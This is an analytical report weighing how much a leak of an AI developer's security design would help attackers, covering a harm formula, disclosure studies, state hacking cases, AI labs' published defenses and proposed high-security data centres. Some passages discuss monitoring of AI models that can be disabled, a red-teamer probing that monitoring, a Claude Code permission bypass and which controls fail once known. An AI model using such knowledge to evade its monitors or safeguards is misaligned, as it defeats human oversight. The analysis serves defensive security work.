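This exchange strengthens the case for premise 4, the claim that a release barely weakens the defender against the strongest attackers. An intelligence service with one reliable way into a product may gain almost nothing from a second, even if it has seen very little of the code. But once the maker fixes the flaw, the service needs another way in, and the leaked code becomes valuable to it.

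### A formula for the added harm

Shostack called Swire's model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks things as high or low without attaching numbers. A simple formula shows how the numbers would combine:

**Added harm from a tier = attempts × (1 − share already known) × rise in success per attempt × harm per success**

A tier is a class of attackers, such as states or criminals. The share already known is the fraction of the leaked material that those attackers had before the leak. The rise in success is how much more likely an attempt is to work if the attacker knows all of the material rather than none of it.

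Suppose the source code of a widely used firewall leaks. The figures below are invented, cover one year and measure harm in arbitrary units.

- **States:** 20 attempts × 0.1 × 0.05 × 50 = 5
- **Criminals:** 2,000 attempts × 0.95 × 0.01 × 2 = 38

States already know 90 percent of the material. Full knowledge would raise their chance of success per attempt by five percentage points, compared with one for criminals, and each state success does 25 times as much harm. But criminals try 100 times as often and know only 5 percent of the material, so they account for 38 of the 43 units of added harm. The argument holds in this case because the release mainly helps weaker attackers, and the added harm from states is a tenth of what it would have been if they had known nothing.

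The result depends heavily on states already knowing 90 percent of the material, the figure outsiders are least able to check. If states knew half the material, their added harm would be 25. If they knew less than 24 percent, it would exceed the criminals' 38. If AI tools let criminals rebuild four-fifths of the code from the shipped program, the leak would give them only the remaining fifth, and their added harm would fall to 2,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 2 = 8. States that knew half the code would then add more harm than criminals, even though the leak would do less harm overall.

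### New attempts and uneven knowledge

The formula assumes that attackers try as often after the leak as before, but a leak can draw new attempts. Even the most capable states have to ration their serious operations, and a leak makes one target easier to attack than the others. Suppose five more state operations follow the firewall leak, each with a one-in-four chance of success. They would add 5 × 0.25 × 50 = 62.5 units, more than all the harm in the original example. Some of these operations would otherwise have hit another company, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the firewall's maker.

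Some of the material is also more useful than the rest. The tenth that states lack may be old test code, or it may be the list of flaws waiting for a fix. If that tenth accounts for half the total value, the states' figure rises from 5 to 25. Shostack's point lowers the figure, because an attacker who already knows enough to get in gains less than the formula predicts. The share already known should therefore measure useful knowledge rather than lines of code, which makes it even harder to estimate.

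An average can also hide large differences between states. The 90 percent could mean either that every service has nine-tenths of the code, or that services with all of it make 18 of the 20 attempts and services with none make the other two. The formula gives 5 in both cases, but in the second, all the added harm comes from services that could not read the code until it leaked. A company worried about one country should do the calculation for that country alone.

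Who benefits from a leak also changes over time. According to the Dark Reading column *Disclosure Helps Bad Guys*, when a new way of attacking websites becomes public, only a few people at first have the skill to profit from it, and script kiddies have to wait for somebody to release a tool. The strongest attackers may therefore be the main ones to benefit soon after a leak, even if criminals do more damage over the whole year. AI has probably shortened the wait, since a criminal can now ask a model to write the tool.

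### Attacks after full and limited disclosure

No public study has measured the figures in the formula for a source-code leak. The closest evidence concerns individual flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham compared full disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells everyone as quickly as possible, with limited disclosure, in which the finder first tells the maker or security companies to give them a head start on attackers.

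In a post for LSE's business blog, the researchers say they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Bhattacharya, who summarized the paper for a university course, says the alerts came from a security company's clients in 2006 and 2007, and that the researchers matched them with details of each flaw from a US government database. They estimated how fast attacks spread from firm to firm, how likely a firm was to suffer its first attack on a given day, and the total number of attacks.

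Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) report in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* that full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more firms. Attacks both started and ended sooner, so the total number did not change. The effect was larger when people were reporting many flaws at once, which suggests that attackers take advantage of busy defenders.

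| Outcome | Effect of full disclosure, compared with limited |
|---|---|
| Speed at which attacks spread | Faster |
| Risk of a firm's first attack | Higher |
| Share of firms attacked | Higher, but only slightly in the 2013 version |
| Total number of attacks | Unchanged; slightly lower in the 2013 version |

The 2013 version is Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, which used data from the same number of clients. The clearest effect was on the timing of attacks. Mitra and Ransbotham think attacks ended sooner because full disclosure also made defenders act sooner, and attackers moved on once a flaw stopped working. According to notes on the blog rud.is from a 2011 talk about the research, makers fixed immediately disclosed flaws faster than others, which supports this explanation, but the data did not support immediate disclosure for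 every flaw.

The study gives some reason to think that a leak need not increase the total number of attacks. But both kinds of flaw in the study eventually became public, so it compares early publication with late publication, whereas a company whose code leaks has lost a secret it might have kept for good. Its defenders also can't solve the problem with one patch, because nobody has yet listed the flaws in the code.

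The study also provides little evidence about top-tier attackers. Intrusion detection systems mostly raise alerts for attacks they have rules to recognize, and careful state attackers design their operations to avoid triggering any. Even if the systems had caught a few hundred state operations, these would make no visible difference to a total of 2.4 billion alerts. The results therefore mostly describe criminals and automated attacks, the weaker attackers that both sides already expect to benefit.

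### State hackers who used public material

Other cases show that state hackers do use what becomes public. In July 2015 someone leaked internal files from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spying software to governments. The files included source code and a flaw in Flash Player that Adobe did not yet know about. Within days, the security firm FireEye caught two Chinese groups using the flaw in phishing emails, and another firm, ESET, caught a Russian group using it too. If all these groups had already known of equally good flaws, they would have had little reason to hurry. They probably rushed because Adobe was about to fix the flaw for most users.

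The leak of the National Security Agency's tools was much more expensive. In June 2017, two months after the final release, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It used two of the leaked exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, and the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. The attackers also used methods that didn't depend on the leak. They got in through a Ukrainian accounting program's updates, and NotPetya spread partly by stealing passwords. Even so, one state operation that used leaked tools did more damage than most criminal groups ever will, so the 25-to-1 ratio of harm in the firewall example may be too low.

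In August 2024 Google's Threat Analysis Group reported that hackers had planted exploits on Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024 to attack visitors' iPhones and Android phones. Google attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to APT29, which Western governments connect with the SVR, the Russian service that broke into Microsoft in 2020. The campaign did not begin with a leak, but its exploits were identical or strikingly similar to ones that the spyware vendors Intellexa and NSO Group had used before Apple and Google knew of the flaws. By the time of the Mongolian attacks, fixes were available, so the exploits worked only on phones that had not been updated.

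Google did not know how the group had got the exploits. The flaws were public by then, but spyware vendors do not publish their exploits, so the group may have bought or stolen them. The case is weak evidence about public releases, but better evidence that even a top-tier attacker can have a use for other people's work. The SVR's hackers used secondhand exploits even though they can surely find flaws of their own.

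State hackers also use flaws that are already public. In October 2020 the National Security Agency listed 25 publicly known flaws that Chinese state hackers were using or looking for. Attacking with a known flaw lets a service save its zero-days for targets that have installed their updates. None of these cases shows a state learning a company's defensive design from a leak. An outsider would find that much harder to detect than a copied exploit.

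### What a release gives a state that had the material

The formula understates the gain for an intelligence service that already has everything in a leak. It gives a gain of zero, but a release can change what the service does with its copy.

One benefit of a public leak is that it can confirm what an attacker already has. An intelligence service that bought a set of network plans from an employee can't be sure that the plans are complete or that the company didn't plant them. If the same plans appear in a public leak, the service can be more confident in basing an expensive operation on them. Confirmation matters less to hackers who copied the files themselves, as F5's intruders did.

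A leak may also contain newer versions of the tools an attacker has, but Buckeye's copy of one American tool already supported newer versions of Windows than the leaked copy did.

A state intelligence service may gain more from other people's analysis of a leak than from the files themselves. After a big leak, researchers and hobbyists read the material and publish explanations, often within days. The service gets this work free and can concentrate on what they missed. This benefit is smaller now that a service can have AI models read a stolen archive in private, but thousands of curious outsiders will still think of questions that one team did not.

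The least obvious benefit is that a release makes attacks harder to attribute. A spy who uses a secret may reveal that they have it. Swire gives the example of the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States during the First World War. British intelligence had decoded the message but did not want Germany to know that it could read German codes, so it worked hard to make the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government. A service that has secretly stolen a company's code faces the same problem, because an attack that depends on the code may show the company that the code was stolen. After a public release, the same attack could have come from anyone.

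NotPetya may be an example. The Finnish security company F-Secure saw signs in the program's timestamps that its developers had the two exploits in February 2017, two months before the public release. Hackers can fake timestamps, so this is only a hint. If the timestamps are real, the developers already had the tools, and the release helped hide the attackers by making the same tools available to everyone. Even so, Western governments publicly blamed Russia within eight months of the attack.

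A release can also leave a state worse off. An exploit loses its value when everyone has it and the software's maker fixes the flaw, so the states that held the most exploits beforehand can lose the most. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the tool became public, and the NSA lost a tool it had used for years. The same update fixed one of the two flaws that Buckeye's own tool relied on. Similarly, when a company rebuilds its network after a leak, the plans that a foreign service stole earlier are no longer accurate.

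### What defenders gain from outside review

The formula also leaves out how a release helps defenders. In *Debating Full Disclosure*, Schneier calls public scrutiny "the only reliable way to improve security". He argues that the case for secrecy rests on two false assumptions: that hackers can't find flaws on their own, and that companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody knows about.

In the firewall example, a small improvement in security can outweigh the 43 units of added harm. If outside reviewers find enough flaws to lower every attempt's chance of success by one percentage point, the maker avoids 2,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 40 units of harm from criminals and 20 × 0.01 × 50 = 10 from states, for a total of 50. But attackers can start on the day of the leak, while defenders benefit only after someone has reported a flaw, the maker has fixed it and customers have installed the update.

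A post from CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, takes the opposite view, arguing that security through obscurity "actually works in many cases" and that people who publish flaws to force a fix often harm the public. The post recommends systems with several layers of protection, which can tolerate a disclosed flaw until someone repairs it, but says few consumer systems are built this way. Schneier's view is more persuasive for makers that would otherwise ignore their flaws, while the Purdue view is more persuasive for products whose users rarely update.

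Details of a flaw can be shared with a limited group, but they are hard to contain. Swire argued in 2001 that a company can't explain a flaw to thousands of authorized technicians without hackers finding out. Something similar happened in 2026 with Dirty Frag, a serious flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. Hyunwoo Kim reported it privately under an embargo so that suppliers could prepare fixes before an agreed date. According to jericho.blog's *vulnerability embargos are dead* (2026), information got out anyway and Kim declared the embargo broken. The post argues that full coordination is impossible for such flaws because so many suppliers use Linux.

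Outside review also works much better when code is released on purpose than when it leaks. A leak doesn't come with a community to repair the code, as Felten pointed out in 2004, and honest people who read the code may fear a lawsuit. A company can reduce that fear by promising not to sue people who report flaws and by paying them for what they find.

Leaked plans of an internal network bring even less useful help from outsiders. They can't test a suspected weakness without breaking into the network, and no other company has the same setup to repair. The owner can show the plans to hired reviewers in confidence, but it could have done that without the leak.

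## What outsiders already know about AI developers' defenses

AI developers keep their weights, and the systems that guard them, in data centers they run or rent. Outsiders can learn about these defenses only from what the companies publish, what someone has taken or exposed, and people who work with the defenses.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the computers on which the company trains its models. They run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's Entra ID checks who is signing in, and a widely used program called Kubernetes assigns work to the machines. The network blocks outgoing connections unless the destination is on an approved list. Employees need approval from more than one person to access the storage that holds the model weights, and the permission expires after a set time.

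An intelligence service could learn from this which products to search for flaws, but not which destinations are on the list, who approves requests or how long a permission lasts. OpenAI also said it had "a mosaic of detective controls", meaning tools that notice intruders, but that it was withholding the details. Swire had made a similar distinction in 2001, when he thought openness might suit firewalls but not intrusion detection.

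Anthropic has published more, and over a longer period. Its policy page, which it still updates, includes a list of planned controls from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). These include sweeping its offices for listening devices and setting up honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when someone accesses them. Some of the decoys are fake model weights. Revealing this probably does Anthropic little harm, because a thief who knows that some files are fake still has to work out which ones.

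Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers the measures in place when the company released its model Claude Opus 4. It names six routes an attacker might take, from employees' laptops to the final copying of data, and describes a few of more than 100 new controls. The most unusual is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them over a slow connection, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice. Anthropic only summarized many of its other controls, and the reasons it gave were limited space and security professionals' familiarity with the methods, not secrecy.

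Since February 2026 Anthropic has described its defenses in a series of risk reports. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists ten controls and gives a few specifics. For example, users of privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations even if the password is right. Anthropic removed one appendix and part of a note on the rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights, citing public safety for both.

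The August 2026 report again lists ten controls. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. It was more open about how it monitors its own AI models. It published the share of internal activity that its automated monitors check, from 100 percent in one category to 0.02 percent in another. It also said that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, but described them only in the unredacted version to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data, presumably so that a future model could not read how to escape its monitors.

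OpenAI has also begun to disclose more about its defenses. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes the company made after an incident involving its models and the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI now isolates programs that run code written by its models, and it designed its network so that one compromised program cannot reach the internet by itself. It admitted that many research jobs did not yet meet the new standard and were still on hold. These barriers are mainly meant to contain AI models, but they would also slow down a human intruder.

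Readers of these documents learn what kinds of defenses the two companies use, but little about how the companies have set them up. A capable state service could have guessed most of this outline, since the companies say that many of the controls are standard practice. Premise 1 is true of the outline, but premise 2, that weaker attackers do not have the material, is false because anyone can download the documents. A leak that only repeated the outline would give any attacker almost nothing new.

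### Apple's open design

Apple went much further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It publishes the software that runs on them, and a phone sends data to a server only after cryptographically verifying that the server is running a published version. In October 2024 Apple released a security guide, the source code of some components and a tool that lets researchers run the server software on a Mac. It offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

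This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle. Apple keeps its cryptographic keys and the source code of many components secret, but it expects attackers to study the system. It has a commercial reason to be this open, because it promises users that not even Apple can read their requests, and outsiders can't check that promise without seeing the software. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly want to stop people from stealing their weights, and customers don't need to verify that.

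Private Cloud Compute also does one job, and Apple controls every version of it. A research cluster changes constantly, and OpenAI said it sometimes has to make exceptions to its rules so that research can continue. Apple's example therefore shows that an AI company can publish the design of a system that serves customers. It is weaker evidence that a company could safely publish the plans of the network where it develops models, which Apple has not done.

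### What the law makes companies publish

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

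The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must say which attackers their security is meant to stop. They send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive business information.

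Neither set of rules forces a company to publish a working security design. But under the European code a government office receives fuller descriptions, and Anthropic's own policy creates more copies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says a large number of employees will receive the unredacted risk reports, and that the company will work toward having outside organizations review them with few or no redactions.

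Reviewers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the February report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*. The review was about automated research, not the protection of weights. But according to ai.rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed. A state could try to learn about the unfixed weaknesses by targeting METR instead of Anthropic. No public evidence shows that any state has tried this, but source-code review programs create the same problem.

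The rules also do little to make thefts public. SB 53 requires companies to report the theft of weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury, and it keeps the reports confidential. The European code imposes a broader duty to report serious security breaches, but those reports go to the AI Office. If someone stole only a company's security plans, the public might never hear about it.

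### Break-ins and insiders

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed new AI technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Outsiders learned of the break-in more than a year after OpenAI did.

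Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to prosecutors, he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which kept Google from noticing right away. The files were about chips and data centers, but Ding had also found a gap in Google's defenses by working there, without needing a leak.

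TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, but executives could discuss almost anything in such a room, including security.

That month, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's program for reporting flaws. Cathedral answered that it had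 followed research standards.

Anthropic also had a smaller incident in April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, they could use models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

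| Case | Material reached | Known link to a state | Was security design included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Employees' discussions of AI technology | None | Not reported |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Files on chips and data-center systems | Convicted of economic espionage | Not among the trade secrets prosecutors described |
| Data-labeling contractors, 2026 | Use of unreleased Anthropic models | None | No sign of it |
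| OpenAI engineer, 2026 | Allegedly, conversations in a meeting room | None established | Unknown |
| Cathedral, 2026 | Salary records, messages, customer details | None | Possibly, in the messages |

None of these cases confirms that anyone obtained an AI developer's security architecture. Ding's is the only case in which a court found a link to a foreign government. His conviction does not show that the Chinese government received the files, because economic espionage is a crime of intent.

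The Cathedral case is more worrying than the list of exposed data suggests, because staff who maintain a network often discuss faults and workarounds in messages, as F5's engineers did in the notes that hackers took. Anthropic said that the intruders had not reached its weights or source code, but that statement doesn't cover messages about, for example, a broken access rule. How much Cathedral's agents could have learned depends on whose messages they reached.

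### The Claude Code leak

The best-known exposure at an AI company came from the company's own software release, without an attacker. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, a public site where programmers share JavaScript software. The package contained a 59.8-megabyte source map, a file that lets programmers trace compressed code back to the original. Bun, the tool that builds Claude Code, creates these files by default, and nobody had excluded this one from the release.

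Security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file and posted about it on X. People copied the code to GitHub within hours, and it soon spread to thousands of pages there. Anthropic withdrew the version and sent copyright notices to have the copies removed, but it was too late to get the code back. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) mentions an earlier, similar mistake in February 2025 that exposed how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems.

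Criminals exploited news of the leak within a day. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes GitHub pages that offered the "leaked" code but delivered one program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and another that routes the criminals' internet traffic through the victim's computer. The group behind them had run the same scheme since February under the names of more than 25 other products. Trend Micro found 104 GitHub pages with related keywords created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two of them spread malware.

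These criminals took advantage of people searching for Anthropic's code and did not need the code itself. Their victims were people who wanted to read the leak, and the attacks made Anthropic no easier to break into. This kind of harm fits premise 3, that a release mainly helps weaker attackers, but only because the leak was famous. A leak of equally sensitive code that nobody talked about would not have helped this group.

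The code itself also proved useful. Within days, the security company Adversa AI reported a flaw it had found after the leak. Users can forbid Claude Code to run certain commands, but if an instruction chained more than 50 commands, the tool stopped enforcing the ban and asked for permission instead. Someone could have found this in the compressed version that every user already had. The readable version probably made the search quicker, and it drew in many people who would not otherwise have looked.

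On April 2, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* quotes him as calling Claude "a critical part of our national security operations" and warning about what the country would lose if someone replicated it. Axios printed Anthropic's statement from two days earlier, in which the company blamed human error in packaging the release.

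Gottheimer's warning went further than the leak justified. Nobody can replicate Claude from the leaked code, because it did not include the model's weights. A competitor could copy the way Claude Code directs the model, which would be a commercial loss and might help a foreign developer improve its own coding tool.

The leak also revealed very little about how Anthropic protects its weights. Claude Code runs on customers' computers, and the weights are on a separate network. The leaked files did not include that network's access rules, monitoring or layout, so people are wrong to cite the leak as evidence that AI companies' defenses are already public.

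There were two partial exceptions. According to Trend Micro, the code revealed how Anthropic tries to stop competitors from training their own models on Claude's output, partly by inserting descriptions of tools that do not exist. This defense protects the company's own technology, and a rival who knows about the fake tools can filter them out. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, also told Nolan that the code might disclose nonpublic details of internal systems, which could help sophisticated attackers understand how Anthropic deploys its models and get around its safeguards. If he is right, those attackers would include states, but there is no public report of an attacker using the code in this way.

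### People as the main way in

RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how behind AI systems) examines more systematically how secrets leave AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on AI and security, ten at a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco and ten separately. The experts judged which attacks would be feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and the team combined their yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5.

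The study lists 44 ways to obtain such insights. Most come from RAND's earlier work on model weights, but six are new, including questioning employees without their noticing, approaching former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The workshop participants considered human intelligence the most serious category, which also covers bribery, extortion, seduction and planting a spy among job applicants. They also worried about employees who mean no harm but say too much at a conference or a party.

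According to the experts, even amateurs could exploit badly configured systems and former employees. Both routes rely on the defender's mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill. This is a problem for premise 2, because if an amateur could get a secret from a careless employee, others besides states may know it even before it leaks.

Some of RAND's reasoning clearly applies to security designs, although RAND did not study them. Like a training technique, a security design exists in documents, code, messages and people's heads. Parts of it can be explained in a sentence, such as which activity the monitors rarely check. Many people know a little about the design, because every employee runs into the controls at work. Some people outside the company do too. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to use equivalent controls, and staff at those partners presumably know how some of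 those controls work. An intelligence service could learn a lot by talking to ten such people, even if none of them handed over a file.

Other parts of the study apply less well to security. A good training technique works at any AI company, so researchers take it with them when they change jobs, and rivals are eager to hire them. One company's network layout is useful only for attacking that company, so competitors have no legitimate use for it. Security designs therefore probably spread by accident less than research ideas do, and someone usually has to go looking for them. A company can also change its access rules after an employee leaves, but that person will still know its training methods.

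Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method has little value to a thief without the computers and engineers to apply it. But anyone able to mount an attack can use a stolen security design, even without a data center.

The study also warns that AI assistants inside a company may show employees information they don't have permission to see. This applies to security documents at least as much as to research, since an assistant that can search all of a company's code can probably also find the files that configure its defenses. An attacker who took over one ordinary account might then be able to get those files just by asking the assistant.

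The scores measure what 20 people thought attackers could do. They are good evidence that a determined state could learn an AI company's security design from the people who work with it, but they don't show that any state has done so.

### Evidence of access and assumptions about it

People who say that states have already penetrated the AI companies often skip that distinction. In March 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that he assumed American AI labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night, but he gave no support for this. His partner Ben Horowitz's later claim about secrecy at Google and OpenAI is no better supported.

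The companies' own statements are stronger evidence, but they support a different claim, that a state that tried hard enough could probably get in. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that stopping the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report adds that no other leading AI developer could stop them either. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so these admissions deserve to be taken seriously, but they don't show that a state has tried and succeeded.

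Chinese companies' use of distillation is weak evidence against the idea that China already has everything. In his letter, Gottheimer asked Anthropic to stop companies such as DeepSeek from running distillation campaigns, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is slow and gives an imperfect copy, so a developer that received the original weights every night would have little reason to use it. However, an intelligence service might hold the weights without sharing them with a commercial developer, and the evidence concerns weights rather than security designs.

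ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects thieves to take more interest in its weights as it closes off legitimate ways to extract its models' abilities. A state that had been content with distillation would then have more reason to study how the company protects its weights.

Intruders also learn more about a developer's defenses the further they get. Breaking into a payroll system may reveal little beyond how that system is protected, but reaching the model weights requires finding out who can approve access, which connections the network allows and what sets off an alarm. A state that had stolen an AI developer's weights would therefore already know much of the security design that a leak could reveal. No AI developer has publicly confirmed such a theft.

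Several states have the skill, the companies are obvious targets, and most successful operations never become public, so at least one intelligence service quite likely knows more about some AI developer's defenses than the company has published. Premise 1 requires much more than that. A company whose access rules leak needs to know whether the services it worries about already had the current version of those rules, and the public evidence does not come close to showing that for any AI developer.

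## How much an AI developer loses

A developer whose security plans leak can rarely find out which intelligence services had already read them. It can more easily work out how much each part of the plans would help a service that hadn't read them. How much a part helps depends on whether the defense it describes still works against someone who knows about it, and on how quickly the developer can change that defense.

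### The parts of a security architecture

The table rates eight parts of a security architecture for a developer that keeps its model weights in a data center. The ratings are rough judgments, and a badly built version of any of these defenses would do worse.

| Part | How a state could learn it | Goes out of date in | Cost to change | Still works once known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network layout | Mapping it from inside; builders and hosting partners | Years | High | Mostly, if the isolation is physical |
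| Access rules | Employees; stolen configuration files | Months | Low | Mostly, but the names of approvers help recruiters |
| Limits on outbound data | Staff; test transfers from inside | Months for the setting, years for the equipment | Low for the setting, high for the equipment | Yes, if hardware enforces the limit |
| Hardware trust | Chip makers' papers; taking a chip apart | Years | Very high | Yes, unless the chip has a flaw |
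| Monitoring rules | Security staff; stolen files; risky trial and error | Weeks | Low | Poorly |
| Decoys | Security staff; stolen files; long observation | Days, if the defender moves them | Low | Yes, until the attacker has the list |
| Staff vetting | Applicants; former employees; published policies | Years | High | Mostly |
| Known gaps | Repair lists; testers' reports; outside reviewers | Hours to years, until someone fixes them | Varies widely | No |

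The argument that states already know what a leak would reveal is strongest for hardware trust, in which processors can prove which software they are running and keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip. This protection depends on secret keys in each chip, so knowing the design is not enough to defeat it. States can buy the chips, and Anthropic has published a whitepaper on the principles of protecting weights this way. Some weaknesses are public too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force, points out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's main processor, and that chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. A leak would add little to what is already available, which is fortunate because chip makers need years to add such features.

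Network layout is also slow to change, but a state can't buy a copy of it. Intruders have to map the network from inside, and every scan may set off an alarm, so a leaked diagram saves them time and lowers their risk of being caught. Since the developer can't rebuild a data center in a month, the layout has to protect the weights even from someone who has the diagram. In the draft standard, this protection is meant to come from an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, and from "weight enclaves", inner networks that hold the weights and run only approved code.

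The enclaves also limit how fast data can leave. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out 0.1 megabytes a second, copying them would take about 231 days. A thief who could shrink the weights to a quarter of their size would still need 58 days, and would have to share the connection with the model's ordinary output. Knowing the limit doesn't make the copying faster. Thiergart and colleagues therefore expect the limit to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected", provided the weights are much larger than the output the developer needs to send. If software enforces the limit instead of hardware, an attacker can learn from the design which program to break into first.

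A thief who learns the limit does learn to try another route. Under the draft standard, staff must carry larger transfers on encrypted drives, so a thief who knows this rule would have reason to target the couriers. But the drives would be useless without their keys, which the developer has to store elsewhere.

Similarly, a spy who knows that two people must approve any operation on the weights still has to recruit or impersonate both. The approvers' names are more sensitive than the rule, because a recruiter who has them knows whom to target. A developer can rotate the duty, as the US government's standard security controls suggest, but only among the few people it trusts with the job.

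A foreign intelligence service that knows how a company vets its staff can coach an applicant, but it still needs someone whose history will hold up in interviews with former colleagues. The draft standard proposes five levels of vetting, with fresh checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can, which foreign services surely know too.

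Monitoring rules lose much more of their value. An intruder who knows that an alarm sounds at 500 downloads an hour will stop at 400. The developer can change the alarm threshold in an afternoon, but it may not be able to afford to monitor an activity it had left unwatched.

The worst thing to leak is a gap the developer knows about but hasn't fixed, as the theft of F5's notes on unfixed flaws showed. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* points out that hiding a flaw does not stop someone else from finding it, but secrecy can still give the developer time to repair it. Fixing a firewall rule may take an hour, but a gap in a chip may last until the next generation of chips. The developer loses most if a leak reveals a gap that is hard to close and that no attacker had found.

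### Designs that any state can read

Some designers have published plans for defenses against the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings for running trained models at SL5, the highest security level. The design separates the system into strictly isolated parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. For the most critical components, RAND recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a component meets its specification.

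An intelligence service can download this design, so the design would be useless if it depended on secrecy. A spy who knows that a cable carries data only inward still can't use it to send the weights out. The weights are also safer because the software is fixed and does little, which leaves an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw.

The design is impractical for most AI companies. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make it hard to run a popular chatbot or do research. RAND recommends centers built this way for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It considers the technology proven enough to build them now, but also calls for detailed designs and prototypes first. The design is therefore good evidence that experts think a defense can work even after it is published, but much weaker evidence that this one would. A proof also covers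 only what the specification includes, and the specification may leave out threats such as a bribed employee.

The draft SL5 standard covers training and research as well as running models. Its acknowledgments list Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security; and Rob Joyce, the former White House cybersecurity coordinator. They may not endorse every recommendation, but people responsible for guarding the weights helped write a public description of how to guard them, which suggests that they do not think the general approach needs to be kept secret.

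*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from NIST, the US standards agency, covers threats and security gaps in AI data centers.

### The Tularosa study of decoys

The strongest experimental evidence that secrecy has some value against skilled attackers, even if the best defenses work in public, comes from research on decoys. These are fake machines that a defender mixes in with the real ones.

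*The Tularosa Study* (2019) described an experiment in which more than 130 professional testers attacked a simulated company network. Organizations pay these testers, called red teamers, to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the results for 123 of the testers.

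The researchers assigned the testers at random to four groups. Two groups faced a network of 50 real machines, and the other two faced the same 50 plus 50 decoys. The researchers warned one group of each kind that "There may be deception on the network." Each tester worked alone for a day, playing a state-backed attacker who already had a foothold in the company. The simple decoys answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attack on them failed.

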